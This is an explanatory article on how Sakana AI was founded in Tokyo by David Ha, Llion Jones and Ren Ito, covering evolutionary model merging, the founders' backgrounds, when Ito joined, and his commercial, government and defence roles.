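# Ren Ito and the founding of Sakana AI with David Ha and Llion Jones

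## The company and its three founders before 2023

Sakana AI is an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo that does research and sells AI systems to Japanese companies and public bodies. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in July 2023. Its website lists Ha as chief executive, Jones as chief technology officer and Ito as chairman. Ito began as chief operating officer (COO). The company started as a research company and began selling products in earnest in 2026, as its sales chief explains in *Taking Japan-Born AI Products to the World* (2026). One product, Fugu, assigns parts of a task to several AI models, including other companies' models, which Sakana AI calls orchestration. By November 2026 the company was considering a stock-market listing in both Japan and the United States, according to *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026). *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up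 Defense-Related Unit* (2026) reported later that month that the company had set up a unit for defense-related work.

*Sakana* is Japanese for fish. The logo shows a school of fish, with one red fish swimming away from the rest. When Sakana AI announced its first large sale of shares in January 2024, it explained that the school stands for a coherent whole arising from simple rules, and the red fish for a wish not to do what everyone else does. Ha was still using the image in October 2026, when he told a symposium audience that intelligence lies in the school and not in any single fish (Sakana AI, 2026).

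### Collective intelligence and evolutionary model merging

The company calls this idea *collective intelligence*, meaning that many cooperating models produce a result together. Ha described it to Reuters in August 2023, in a story The Hindu published as *Top ex-Google Brain researchers start AI research company in Tokyo*. He imagined a large number of smaller models, each with its own strength and its own smaller set of data, communicating to solve a problem, though he added that this was just an idea. In a March 2024 interview, NYU Law's *Ren Ito LLM ’04, co-founder and COO of Sakana AI*, Ito compared the company's approach to a bee colony whose foragers tell each other where the food is. He said the system would collect several models' answers to a question and combine the best parts.

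In both pictures, the models stay separate and exchange their outputs. *Evolutionary model merging*, the technique that first drew attention to the company, instead fuses several models into one.

A language model is at bottom a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training has set. Take two models that began as copies of the same base model and then had further training on different material. Their lists still line up, position by position, so a programmer can simply average them. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists and λ is the share of the first, the merged model is

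θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Suppose the first model writes good Japanese but is hopeless at maths, and the second is the other way round. Nobody knows in advance which λ will give a child with both skills. So a program tries 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives each of the three children the same maths test in Japanese. Say they score 20, 35 and 31. The program discards the first, keeps the other two as parents, and tries new values near and between them, perhaps 0.6 and 0.7. Then it scores those, and so on. None of this involves training, so the main expense is running the tests. In the explanation that Sakana AI (2024) gave, only the fittest models survive "to repopulate the next generation". (The actual algorithm keeps parents in a looser sense. It draws each generation's settings from a probability distribution and shifts that distribution towards whatever scored well.)

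The real experiment had more settings than one λ. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) started from a Japanese model, Shisa Gamma, and two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel, all derived from the open model Mistral 7B. The test was 250 school maths problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, which is partly why the English maths models did badly. The search scored its candidates on 1,069 other problems, so it could not tune them to the test.

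| Model | Maths in Japanese (% correct) | General Japanese (average of nine tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Abel and Shisa Gamma, evolved path through their layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| All three, mixed weights, ready-made settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| All three, mixed weights, evolved settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |

The merge of just two models used a second method, which leaves the weights unchanged. A model processes text in successive layers, and each of these two had 32. The program lined up three copies of the full set of 64 layers and used an evolutionary search to switch each of the 192 positions on or off. The merged model was better at maths than both originals, but worse than either at general Japanese.

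The three-model merge is the more impressive result. It scored 52.0 when evolution chose the settings, compared with 35.2 for a merge of the same source models that used the same family of formula without evolution. No source model scored above 43.2 after ordinary further training on the same 1,069 problems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 50.4 on this test, and GPT-4 scored 78.8.

Merging relies on models that somebody else has already paid to train, and it cannot replace that training. Akiba and colleagues note that the Japanese training behind Shisa Gamma used 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) and probably more than 10,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. In October 2026 the company announced that it would do its own pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and hoped to release a first small model in spring 2027.

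*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2025, and Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* later extended the method so that evolution also decides where to divide the models before combining them. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes evolutionary search as a standard way to find a merging recipe, but notes that Bayesian optimisation can reach competitive quality with far fewer trial merges.

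### Llion Jones

Jones is one of the eight people who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind every model in that table. He comes from Wales, learned to program at 14 and joined Google in 2011 to work on language, according to Lux Capital's *Our Investment in Japan’s Sakana AI*, an admiring account by the firm that led Sakana's first funding round.

Before 2017 the leading language systems were mostly recurrent, meaning they handled a sentence one word at a time, with each step waiting for the one before. This made training slow and links between distant words hard to learn. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed dropping the recurrence and relying on a mechanism called attention. In each layer the model compares every word with the others to work out how relevant each one is, then updates the word with a mixture of the rest, weighted by relevance.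 These comparisons can all run at the same time, which suits graphics chips. The larger version trained in three and a half days on eight such chips and beat the previous best English-to-German translation systems by more than two points on BLEU, the usual score for machine translation. Today's language models descend from this design.

Reuters called Jones the fifth author of "Attention Is All You Need". He is fifth in the printed list, but according to a footnote, the order is random and all eight authors contributed equally. The same footnote credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first transformers. Jones tried out new variants of the model, was responsible for the initial code, and worked on running the model efficiently and on visualising what it did. Lux Capital also credits him with the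 paper's title. It is therefore fair to call Jones a co-inventor of the transformer, but not its sole inventor.

Jones fell in love with Japan on a holiday and moved in 2020 to Tokyo, where he worked on models that read text character by character. He left Google in August 2023, the last of the eight to go. He told CNBC that he bore the company no ill will and blamed "big company-itis", in an interview reposted as Newsio's *Google A.I. researcher says he left to build a startup* (2023). He complained that the bureaucracy had grown until "I just felt like I couldn’t get anything done", in a passage that also appears in Silicon UK's *Influential Google Researcher Leaves To Co-Found ‘Sakana AI’*. He wanted to look beyond the transformer, the design that had made his name, and told Reuters that Sakana AI would work on new architectures, while the rest of the field kept making transformers larger.

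### David Ha

Ha came to AI from finance. After studying engineering science at the University of Toronto, he traded derivatives and became a managing director at Goldman Sachs in Japan, where he ran interest-rate trading. In 2012 he began posting AI experiments on an anonymous blog. Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, hired him in 2016, and he later led its research team in Tokyo.

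His work there led fairly directly to Sakana AI's. He led the development of EvoJAX, software for running evolutionary algorithms on AI chips, and the merging experiment later used it for the layer-by-layer search. His interest in evolution seems to go back further, to experiments he recalled at the 2026 symposium. He had a program design a two-legged walking robot with as small a body and as little energy use as possible, and it produced a small machine that walked like an insect. When he removed the limits, it produced an enormous robot with no brain, which reached the goal by falling on it. Ha concluded that intelligence comes from constraints, a belief that suits the company he heads, which has much less computing power than its American rivals.

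Ha left Google in 2022 to lead research at Stability AI, according to Silicon UK, and Reuters also described him as its head of research. The best evidence is Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Head of Research Resigns From Startup*, published on 27 June 2023, the month he resigned. Some accounts of his career omit this job, including Lux Capital's and the biography on Sakana AI's website. The founding-team list from January 2024 gives his background as Google Brain and Goldman Sachs, although it credits Takuya Akiba and Makoto Shing with time at Stability AI. The omission matters to the founding story because Ren Ito was Stability AI's COO at the time, and he and Ha were both executives there until June 2023.

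Stability AI, a London company launched in 2019, raised more than $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024). It is best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of image-generating models. Because the models were open, anyone could download and alter them, and hobbyists soon began averaging their altered versions together. Akiba and colleagues recall that, for a while, the most popular Stable Diffusion models were these merges rather than the originals. Ha was probably well placed to see users merging models by hand, a process Sakana AI would later automate.

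### Ren Ito

Ito is the founder without a research background. He earned a law degree from the University of Tokyo in 2001 and joined Japan's foreign ministry the same year. He added degrees from New York University's law school in 2004 and Stanford in 2005. The clearest source for these dates is the University of Tokyo's Japanese-language speaker biography, *登壇者プロフィール*. He served at the embassy in Washington, then worked in Tokyo on security relations with the United States and a trade agreement with the European Union. He also interpreted for the prime minister, and told NYU that he was the only other person in the room at one of the prime minister's meetings with President Obama.

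From 2011 he worked at the World Bank in Washington. The English profile attached to *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), gives his time there as "for 11 years". That cannot be right, because the same profile dates his job at Mercari from 2015. Eleven years from 2011 would run to 2022, and eleven years ending in 2015 would have begun in 2004, before his Stanford degree and his work at the ministry. This is probably a translation error. The interview first appeared in Japanese, where writers often shorten 2011年 ("the year 2011") to 11年, which can also mean "eleven years".

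Ito probably spent three years at the World Bank. The Org's *Ren Ito*, a directory entry and so not the strongest evidence, lists him as an adviser to one of the Bank's executive directors from September 2011 to August 2014, then back at the foreign ministry for a year. Later biographies, such as AI for Good's *Commissioner — Ren Ito*, published by a United Nations agency, say he was a diplomat for "15 years". The period from 2001 to 2015 is a little over fourteen years, so that figure fits only if the World Bank posting counts as diplomatic service. The same biography says he represented Japan on the Bank's board, a generous description of an adviser to a board member.

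Ito joined Mercari in 2015 because a friend from high school had started it. The company runs a smartphone app, released in 2013, on which people sell each other second-hand goods. By 2016 it was Japan's first "unicorn", a private start-up worth at least $1 billion, according to BloombergQuint's *Mercari's Top-of-Range IPO Mints a New Japanese Billionaire* (2018). Ito was the executive in charge of global business and became chief executive of Mercari Europe. His biographies also credit him with a part in the company's stock-market debut in June 2018, which NYU Law calls a "$6 billion initial public offering". The sale raised at most $1.2 billion and valued the company at $3.7 billion, according to Reuters' *Japan's marketplace Mercari chases U.S. growth with $1.2bn IPO* (2018). The $6 billion figure is Mercari's value after its shares jumped on their first day of trading. *Japan start-up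 Mercari soars in first day of Tokyo trade* (2018) puts that value at about $6.37 billion.

Unlike Ha and Jones, Ito had helped take a Japanese start-up abroad and knew how the Japanese government worked by the time he became COO of Stability AI in 2022.

Ito's job at Stability AI ended in June 2023, the month Ha resigned, and the company gave two accounts of Ito's departure. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told Bloomberg that Ito was "let go" in a wider leadership reshuffle. A company spokesperson, quoted by the news site Analytics Drift, said Ito had left to pursue other interests and Ha for personal reasons. Mostaque's account is on the record, but he was hardly a neutral witness to the loss of two senior executives in one month. Ito did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Mostaque resigned the following March, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Stability AI’s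 Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*.

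## How and when Ito became the third founder

Ha and Jones started Sakana AI, and Ito joined them later, probably in the autumn of 2023. The exact date is not public, but he was on the team by January 2024, when the company announced its first funding.

### From registration to the first funding

Sakana AI was legally established in July 2023, though it may have existed mostly on paper at that point. Bloomberg's *AI Researcher Who Helped Write Landmark Paper Is Leaving Google* (2023) reported on 11 July that Jones was preparing to leave Google Japan later that month and planned to take some time off before starting a company. Silicon UK puts his departure in August. Ha and Ito had both left Stability AI in June.

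Ha and Jones announced the company on 17 August. Reuters reported, in a story published by The Hindu, that the two had founded the company and that it would not disclose its funding. McKay, in *New Startup Sakana AI Wants To Build Nature-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, also described two founders and mentioned that they had already brought in an academic researcher. Neither report mentioned Ito.

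Three months later, Sakana AI still officially had two founders. On 13 November it announced a research agreement with NTT, Japan's largest telecoms group, to develop an "AI constellation" of many small models that link up according to the task, so that only the models needed have to run. In the joint press release, NTT (2023) and Sakana AI stated that Ha and Jones had established the company in Tokyo that year. The release is better evidence than the August news stories because Sakana AI co-issued it.

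In February 2025 an innovation subcommittee at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) received a presentation about Sakana AI. One slide, which METI (2025) put online, dates the start of the company's activity to December 2023, "with three founding members" in translation, and shows Ha, Jones and Ito with their titles. Taken literally, the date is wrong, because by December the company had been public knowledge for more than three months and had signed its agreement with NTT. It also probably had more than three people by then, given the researcher McKay had mentioned in August. Perhaps December is when the company began operating in earnest with all three founders in place. This is a guess, but it would explain the date on the slide.

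In January 2024 Sakana AI announced a $30 million seed round (a start-up's first substantial sale of shares), led by Lux Capital with Khosla Ventures as the other main backer. NTT DOCOMO Ventures (2024), which invested on NTT's behalf, put the sum at about 4.5 billion yen in a notice on 17 January. It called this one of the largest first rounds any Japanese start-up had raised, a comparison based on Sakana AI's own research. NTT became the largest Japanese shareholder. Sony and the telecoms company KDDI also invested, as did several well-known people in AI, including Google's Jeff Dean.

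The company's announcement lists Ito third in a "founding team" of nine, with Mercari and the foreign ministry beside his name but no title. The list does not separate founders from early employees, so it shows that he had joined but not in what role. Lux Capital was clearer, calling him a co-founder who led the company commercially. Even so, in the same announcement Lux introduced Ha and Jones as the co-founders, credited them with assembling the team of nine, and mentioned Ito only near the end.

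NYU Law wrote in a March 2024 profile that Ito launched Sakana AI "in January". The writer presumably mistook the funding announcement, made that month, for the launch.

### Ha's account of recruiting Ito

Ha gave the fullest explanation of how Ito joined when Tim Romero interviewed him on the podcast *Disrupting Japan* in 2026. Ha and Ito knew each other from start-up events before they overlapped at Stability AI, where Ito worked in Britain and Ha worked remotely from Japan. Ha described himself as a contractor there, although Bloomberg and Reuters both called him head of research, and he may well have been both.

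Ha and Ito cannot have been colleagues at Stability AI for long. Ha joined Google in 2016 and stayed for six and a half years, as he recalled in *How an anonymous blog during the neural network winter led to Japan’s…*, a Lux Capital podcast from early 2024. That puts his move to Stability AI in the second half of 2022, and both men had left by the end of June 2023. Still, Ha told Romero that the best way to find co-founders is to work with them at another company first. He also hired many of the early employees from among people he had worked with at Google, Goldman Sachs and elsewhere.

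The first reason Ha gave for wanting a third founder was that he and Jones were both foreigners. He said a company in Japan "cannot just be two foreigner guys", especially if it hopes to be the country's frontier AI company, meaning one that tries to advance the most capable AI. He said he was lucky to be able to recruit his friend Ren Ito, and mentioned Ito's time running Mercari's European business.

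Ha's account also gives an order of events, though no dates. He co-founded the company with Jones "at the beginning", and the two announced it. Ha then worked on the technology while investors got in touch, some perhaps because he had a following on Twitter. Many already knew him from his years at Google's headquarters in California. He chose to raise the money mainly from Silicon Valley, where he thought it was easier to get. Seed investors want as much of the round as they can get, because the shares will never be cheaper if the company survives. Ha said that left little room for anyone else, but the company still included NTT, Sony and KDDI.

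It is less clear when Ha first raised the idea with Ito. Romero suggested that Ha had in effect told Ito, while they were at Stability AI, that he had a better idea. "Yeah, something like that," Ha replied. So the two may have discussed a company before either left, even if Ito did not join until later. Ha's statements are consistent with an agreement in principle in the spring and a formal start in the autumn, but also with a first serious conversation in September.

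### Ito's reasons

Ha told Romero that the three founders had different motives. Ito explained his own to NYU Law in March 2024. He said it was an exciting time because AI had no winners yet, and that this was "partially" why he had co-founded Sakana AI. He also believed that a different way of making generative AI could produce models as powerful as the leaders' for much less money.

He compared the state of the field to the arrival of Windows 95, when people had the operating system but were still waiting for programs like Excel and PowerPoint to make it useful. (Both programs are older than Windows 95.) If generative AI was at that stage, it was not too late for a newcomer to enter.

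Sakana was following the cheaper path in practice at the time. On the Lux podcast, Ha said that if the company had spent its whole $30 million on the first day on a three-year cloud computing contract, its researchers would have felt obliged to keep all those machines busy and ended up doing the same large-scale engineering as everyone else. Instead, he bought a few workstations, each with two graphics chips, and told the researchers that these were what they had for experiments.

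Ito's explanation accounts for his interest in an AI start-up in 2023, but it does less to explain why he chose Sakana AI, or when. He was speaking to his old law school for a profile about careers, and the published interview does not cover the end of his job at Stability AI, which had left him free to do something new. He also does not mention that Ha thought the company needed a Japanese founder. The two accounts do not really conflict, since Ha was explaining why he wanted Ito, while Ito was describing his own interest in AI. But Ha's account is the relevant one for how Ito became the third founder.

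### In what sense Ito is a co-founder

"Co-founder" is not a legal term and can mean someone who was there when the company was registered, someone who joined before outsiders invested, or someone the company calls a founder. Ito has a strong claim to the title if the company's own description is enough, but a weak one if he had to be there at registration.

In Japanese company law, the nearest thing to a founder is an incorporator, who signs the new company's articles and takes at least one of its first shares. The public register lists directors but not incorporators, so even an entry from July 2023 would not settle who founded Sakana AI. No known document shows that Ito took part in the registration. The biographies from the University of Tokyo and JST state that he co-founded the company in 2023, but that would be equally true if he had joined in December. Ha's account, in which he began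 with Jones and then recruited Ito, suggests that Ito did not take part.

Registration is a poor test of who founded the company in any case, because it could exclude Jones too. He was still at Google for at least part of that July and was telling Bloomberg about a company he had not yet started. He could have signed papers while working out his notice, but nobody's view of him as a founder depends on whether he did.

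It matters more whether Ito joined before the investors did. People who join a start-up before then take the risk that it will never raise money, which is usually what separates a late co-founder from a senior hire. The evidence that Ito did so is fairly good. When Romero asked whether the team before the seed round was "just you three", Ha answered, "Yeah, it was just us." He was agreeing with a suggestion nearly three years later, and his answer cannot be true of the whole period, since the company had nine people by the time it announced the round. But it agrees with the METI slide, which shows three founding members in place in December 2023.

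Investors commit their money before anyone announces it, often by weeks or months. Basis Set, one of the smaller seed investors, has a page on its website titled *Sakana* that lists the investment's stage as "Seed" and the year as 2023. The year could be that of the investment or of the company's founding. If it is that of the investment, at least one backer had committed before January 2024, and Ito may have joined while Ha was already negotiating with others. Ito almost certainly joined before the round was complete. He probably also joined before the first investor agreed, but the evidence for that is mostly Ha's own account.

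Sakana AI's website now names Ha, Ito and Jones, in that order, as the people who founded the company in 2023. Ha also said at the company's symposium in October 2026 that he had founded Sakana AI together with Jones and Ito. This does not contradict what he told Romero on the podcast earlier that year, because there he was describing who came first.

Accounts of who founded Sakana AI differed at first. The November 2023 press release listed two founders, and the January announcement described a founding team of nine. A few weeks later Grace Isford, a partner at Lux Capital, called Ha, Jones and Ito "the three co-founders", and in March Ito told NYU that he had co-founded the company. When Sakana AI released its first merged models in early 2024, Reuters still named only Ha and Jones as the founders, in a story excerpted by the news site OODA Loop.

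Because of this slowness, the earlier silence about Ito is weak evidence of when he joined. The press release with NTT on 13 November does not mention him, but neither does the notice from NTT DOCOMO Ventures in January, when he was on Sakana AI's own published list. The January notice describes Ha and Jones in nearly the same words as the November release, so whoever wrote it had probably reused the old paragraph. It also dates the founding to August 2023, the month of the public announcement. Ito's absence from the November release therefore proves little, and his absence from the August reports not much more. Ha's recollection of the order of events is the main reason to think that Ito joined after August, and the main reason to think that he had joined by the end of the year is one line on a slide from 2025.

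## How the founders divided the work

The founders' first titles suggest that Ha ran the company as chief executive, Jones oversaw the technology as chief technology officer, and Ito handled the business as chief operating officer. Lux Capital similarly wrote in January 2024 that Ito led the company commercially. A year later MUFG (2025), the group that owns Japan's largest bank, introduced Ito as the leader of Sakana AI's business division. MUFG had invested in the company and begun working with it, so it presumably knew his role.

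At first there was little business to handle. Ha told Romero that the first year was mostly research, with "absolutely no plan for monetization". But Lux was already calling KDDI and Sony "anchor customers" in January 2024. Both had just invested, and a lead investor announcing a deal has good reason to present the other investors as customers. Ha's account is probably more accurate. If so, Ito's commercial work in 2024 may have been mostly finding companies that would invest first and buy later. A slide that Sakana AI showed METI in February 2025 has an arrow from investment by Japan's three biggest banks and other large companies to "collaboration".

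### Ito's two visions

In an interview that JST published in March 2025, Ito said the founders divided their roles to keep two visions in balance. The "vision for development" was to find a completely new way to create AI models, and the "vision for use cases" was to solve the world's problems. He thought it a common mistake to force the two together, because a company needs both and either can crowd out the other. In his view, disappointment will spread through the whole industry if nobody finds good uses for AI, but a company that looks only at uses may kill off research of Nobel Prize quality before it gets anywhere.

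Ito did not say which founder had which vision. Presumably Ha and Jones had the one for development and Ito the one for use cases, though Ito also talked at length about research in the same interview. He called managing researchers "vision management", by which he meant watching where the field is going and giving people a direction that is "different but not too different", about six months ahead of everyone else, not three years. As an example, he said the gains from ever more data and computing power were slowing. He said Sakana AI had doubted from the start that bigger was always better, and had begun work early on reasoning and on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

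Ito also said the founders chose research topics together. They ask themselves which field will come next, and if they see ten promising areas, they hire one expert for each and hope that one of the ten produces a breakthrough. His account doesn't show that he chose the areas, and he may have been explaining a strategy that Ha and Jones had worked out. But he was speaking as one of the people who set the direction, which goes well beyond a COO's usual job.

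The company's organisation charts do not separate the founders either. Sakana AI showed several to job applicants in August 2025, in slides published as *20250807 Applied Engineer Open House* (2025). The two main teams were the R&D Team, which invented methods and wrote papers, and the Applied Team, which built systems for customers under Ryosuke Okuta. The charts put all three founders above both teams, rather than Jones above the first and Ito above the second, as one would expect if each vision had its own founder.

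In March 2025, the month the interview appeared, Sakana AI set up a Business Development Division, which it later said was meant to connect research results with business. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ito's objection to forcing two aims into one, because a company can sell what its researchers find without telling them what to look for.

Jones has been the founder most clearly involved in development. Sakana AI (2026) drew on two of his public arguments when it introduced its Frontier Intelligence Group, a long-term research team, in September 2026. In a debate, he had questioned whether scaling up the transformer with more data and computing power would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, and in a 2025 TED Talk he had argued that the success of the current approach was stifling the research freedom that had produced it. He is less visible in the company's plans for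 its own language models. According to Sakana AI, Ha spoke about the company's general approach at the October 2026 symposium, and Takuya Akiba, its chief scientist, presented the models. Neither Jones nor Ito was listed as a speaker. One event is thin evidence, but it suggests that Jones does not run all the technical work, although he is chief technology officer.

### The bank, the broker and the product team

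MUFG is the best-documented example of Ito's commercial work. In September 2024 the bank became Sakana AI's largest Japanese corporate investor, according to MUFG (2024). The two companies announced a partnership on 19 May 2025. MUFG (2025) said it would last more than three years, while Sakana AI called it a three-year agreement. The Japan Times put its value at ¥5 billion ($34 million), more than Sakana AI had raised in its seed round.

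The aim was to automate the writing of documents that require expert knowledge and complex thinking, such as credit approval memos, in which bank staff set out the case for a loan. Sakana AI planned to build on The AI Scientist, a system it had introduced in August 2024 to automate machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Writing a credit memo, like writing a paper, requires gathering evidence and arguing from it. A six-month pilot was to start in July 2025. By March 2026 the companies were moving an "AI lending expert" into trials on real cases, according to Sakana AI's list of announcements.

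Ito spoke for Sakana AI in the announcement of its deal with MUFG and posed for a photograph with Hironori Kamezawa, MUFG's president. MUFG also retained him personally as its AI Advisor, which is stronger evidence of his involvement, because companies often quote executives on deals that other people negotiated. His duties were to help with networking, keep the management team informed and advise on AI strategy. They resemble the work of a good diplomat as he described it to NYU Law, which is to make friends and connections, and to collect and analyse information.

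The appointment is also a little awkward because Ito was advising a bank on its AI strategy while helping to run a company that the bank partly owned and bought AI from. Sakana AI presented this as an advantage that would keep everyone "aligned with MUFG Bank's grand vision". That may well be true, but an adviser without those ties could more easily recommend a competitor.

Other people did much of the daily work. Okuta, not Ito, represented Sakana AI in a discussion of the collaboration at an MUFG start-up event, which MUFG wrote up in February 2025. According to one of the August 2025 slides, Sakana AI's projects began with *toppu eigyō*, a phrase that usually means selling by a company's top executives, and drew on its wide network. A project manager and engineers then worked out with the customer what to build. The slide does not name Ito, but the MUFG deal fits this pattern, since he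 dealt with the bank's leadership and the Applied Team built the system.

The agreement with Daiwa Securities later in 2025, Sakana AI's first with a securities firm, looks similar. Ito again provided the quotation and appeared in the photograph, this time beside Daiwa's president, Akihiko Ogino. The two companies planned a "Total Asset Consulting Platform" that would use Sakana AI's models to give personal financial advice to clients, from new investors to very wealthy ones. Sakana AI said a joint working group would develop it in stages. In the summer of 2026 the companies began full-scale development, starting with AI to support wealth management. Ito also spoke for the company when Mitsubishi Electric invested in it, as CDO Magazine (2026) reported in April.

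Ito was the public face of these financial deals, although Ha was the one who had been a managing director at Goldman Sachs. Knowledge of finance evidently did not decide who dealt with the banks.

Sakana AI's product team began with discussions among staff, which Ito helped turn into a business, so his part in starting it was smaller than his title might suggest. Sota Omura, who has led the team since February 2026, describes how it began in the company's *From Japan, Products the World Will Use*. Omura joined the Applied Team in July 2025 and soon began gathering younger colleagues to discuss what kinds of product the company could make. Ito then approached him to discuss how to treat model development as part of the company's own business. Omura presented a plan, and the group became partly independent. It separated fully once the company had decided to release its chatbot, Sakana Chat.

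Ha, the chief executive, pushed to release products quickly. Omura said Ha had made it clear that 2026 would be the year Sakana AI shipped products, and that staff heard every day how essential the sequence of releases was. Ha also told Romero that he had dealt with the Silicon Valley investors in the seed round. Ito therefore does not run the business alone. He has represented the company to large Japanese customers, while Ha has stayed involved in fundraising and product strategy.

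### Government work

Ito's experience as a diplomat made him the obvious founder to deal with government, and most of the company's known seats on public bodies are his. In December 2024 he became one of the seven members of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's AI Strategy Council. Two months later he spoke at a METI innovation subcommittee meeting on start-up policy. METI's summary lists him among the invited presenters; he was not a member of the subcommittee.

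At the national level, he has sat on an expert panel on AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's list of its members. In 2026 he also joined a working group on AI and semiconductors, whose ten outside members included the president of Fujitsu and the chairman of Sony, according to a Cabinet Office notice of 12 February 2026. The group was to consider how Japan could strengthen its supply of AI and chips and increase demand for them, and to see a draft plan for public and private investment in April, according to MEXT (2026), the education and science ministry. Sakana AI would gain from more demand for Japanese AI, but so would several of the other companies on the list, and a government that wants to hear from industry has to invite people with commercial interests.

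Ito's AI for Good profile slightly overstates his role by listing him as a member of the Growth Strategy Council, described there as advising the prime minister on AI and chips. The Cabinet Office notice places him on the working group that ministers set up to support the council's discussions on those subjects.

Ito was a founding member of the Global Commission launched in July 2026 by AI for Good, a programme of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. The commission had about 40 leaders from government, industry and international organisations. Marc Benioff of Salesforce was a co-chair, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was another member. Sakana AI (2026) said the commission would discuss trust in AI, its governance and its use in society.

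In the March 2024 interview with NYU Law, Ito said that technology was moving faster than governments or courts could understand it, so companies were increasingly setting their own standards and "unwritten laws" were beginning to form. He still saw growing value in public-private partnerships, which he thought could protect people who use generative AI while encouraging innovation. He named no particular rule or body, so it is hard to say what he would have opposed. His view is convenient for an AI executive because it gives companies a role when governments write the rules, and Ito has since taken several such roles himself.

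Until late 2026, the evidence connects Sakana AI's defence work to the company rather than to Ito. In March 2025 the company won an award for its proposals on biological threats and disinformation at a competition run by the American and Japanese defence authorities. In 2026 it began research for an institute of Japan's defence procurement agency and won a defence ministry contract to study AI for intelligence analysis. Ito may have helped to win this work, but the announcements are not evidence that he did.

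On 27 November 2026, Sakana AI established a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, with Ito as its head. Motoki Sato, who already led the parent company's defence business, became its COO. *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* explained that a separate company would allow strict control of highly classified information. The subsidiary hopes to develop AI for drones and for the armed forces' command and control systems. The defence ministry plans to use Japanese AI in those systems, and a Sakana AI model is among the candidates. Sakana AI said it wanted to make defence and intelligence one of its core businesses, so Ito is now directly in charge of a large part of its plans.

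### From COO to chairman

Ito was no longer COO of the parent company by then. The Cabinet Office still gave him that title on 12 February 2026, but Sakana AI called him "Chairman" in the English version of its announcement about the AI for Good commission. That announcement dates from around the start of July, since the Japanese version places the commission's first meeting "next week", on 8 July. The change therefore came between mid-February and early July 2026, unless the Cabinet Office was using an out-of-date title. Sakana AI does not seem to have announced the change. Its list of announcements includes an office move but not Ito's new title.

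| Date | Document | Title at Sakana AI in English | Title at Sakana AI in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | MUFG and Sakana AI on their partnership | COO | COO |
| 12 February 2026 | Cabinet Office notice | – | COO |
| Around 1 July 2026 | Sakana AI on the AI for Good commission | Chairman | co-founder only |
| Summer 2026 | Sakana AI's interview with Omura | president | 社長 |
| 30 November 2026 | Sakana AI on Sakana Defense | co-founder only | 社長 |

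Ito's new Japanese title, 社長 (*shachō*), normally means "president" and usually refers to the person who runs a company. The usual word for "chairman" is 会長 (*kaichō*), often a post for a former president who has stepped back. The English title alone might suggest that Ito had moved to a more ceremonial role than the Japanese title implies.

"Chairman" is probably Sakana AI's English translation of 社長. Ito is also 社長 in the Japanese announcement of Sakana Defense and "Chairman and CEO" in the English one. The parent company may avoid "president" because Ha is its CEO and the title could make Ito sound like his deputy. However, the English version of Omura's interview calls Ito "president".

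Sakana AI's *About* page lists two representatives, Ha and Ito. That matters more than who is called 社長 or "CEO", because neither title has a fixed meaning in Japanese company law. A representative director can act for a Japanese company in almost all of its business, including signing contracts and going to court. When a company has more than one, each can normally act alone. Sakana AI may require Ito to consult Ha before a large deal, but it generally could not use such a rule to escape a contract with a customer who did not know about the rule.

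The page lists Ito and Ha as representatives, but not Jones, so Ito can commit Sakana AI to a contract on his own authority, just as Ha can. The page gives no date for Ito's appointment, and he may already have had this power as COO, when the company signed with MUFG and Daiwa.

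## Why the founders built the lab in Japan

Ha and Jones already lived in Japan when they started the company. On the Lux Capital podcast in early 2024, Danny Crichton asked Ha why he had chosen Tokyo. Ha said that for him and his co-founders "it's not a choice for us to start a company here". He said Tokyo was home and that he loved the sushi. He had first come with Goldman Sachs, planning to stay two years, and stayed for ten. After working at Google in California, he and some colleagues wrote a four-page proposal asking to move to Japan, and he returned in 2018.

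Ha then saw the choice as staying in Japan or moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. He said that in California he would have faced "200 other competitors", many of them former colleagues from Google Brain, while Japan had good AI companies but more room. Although the Bay Area also had many potential recruits and investors, Ha raised most of his first money from Silicon Valley without moving there, and he said that recruiting in Tokyo was easier than he had expected.

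Most of the founders' other reasons are also reasons for staying, and they gave some of them only years later.

### Hiring researchers

In August 2023 Ha and Jones said they had chosen Tokyo for its researchers and technical infrastructure, Silicon UK reported. But Ito told JST in March 2025 that overseas investors had asked, "Can you get people here in Japan?"

Ito accepted that Silicon Valley had an overwhelming share of the talent. But he thought it a mistake to divide the world into Japan and overseas, and preferred to divide it into "U.S. West Coast and others". Some researchers want to work outside Silicon Valley, and Tokyo can compete for them with London (Google DeepMind), Paris (Mistral) and Toronto (Cohere). He said Sakana AI had hired excellent researchers from abroad, helped by Japan's lasting image as a technological superpower.

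The investors whom Sakana AI quoted in January 2024 had no such doubts. Tony Wang of 500 Global called the speed at which Ha and Jones had attracted talent "staggering". But Wang had just invested in the company, and any investors who were still worried presumably chose not to invest.

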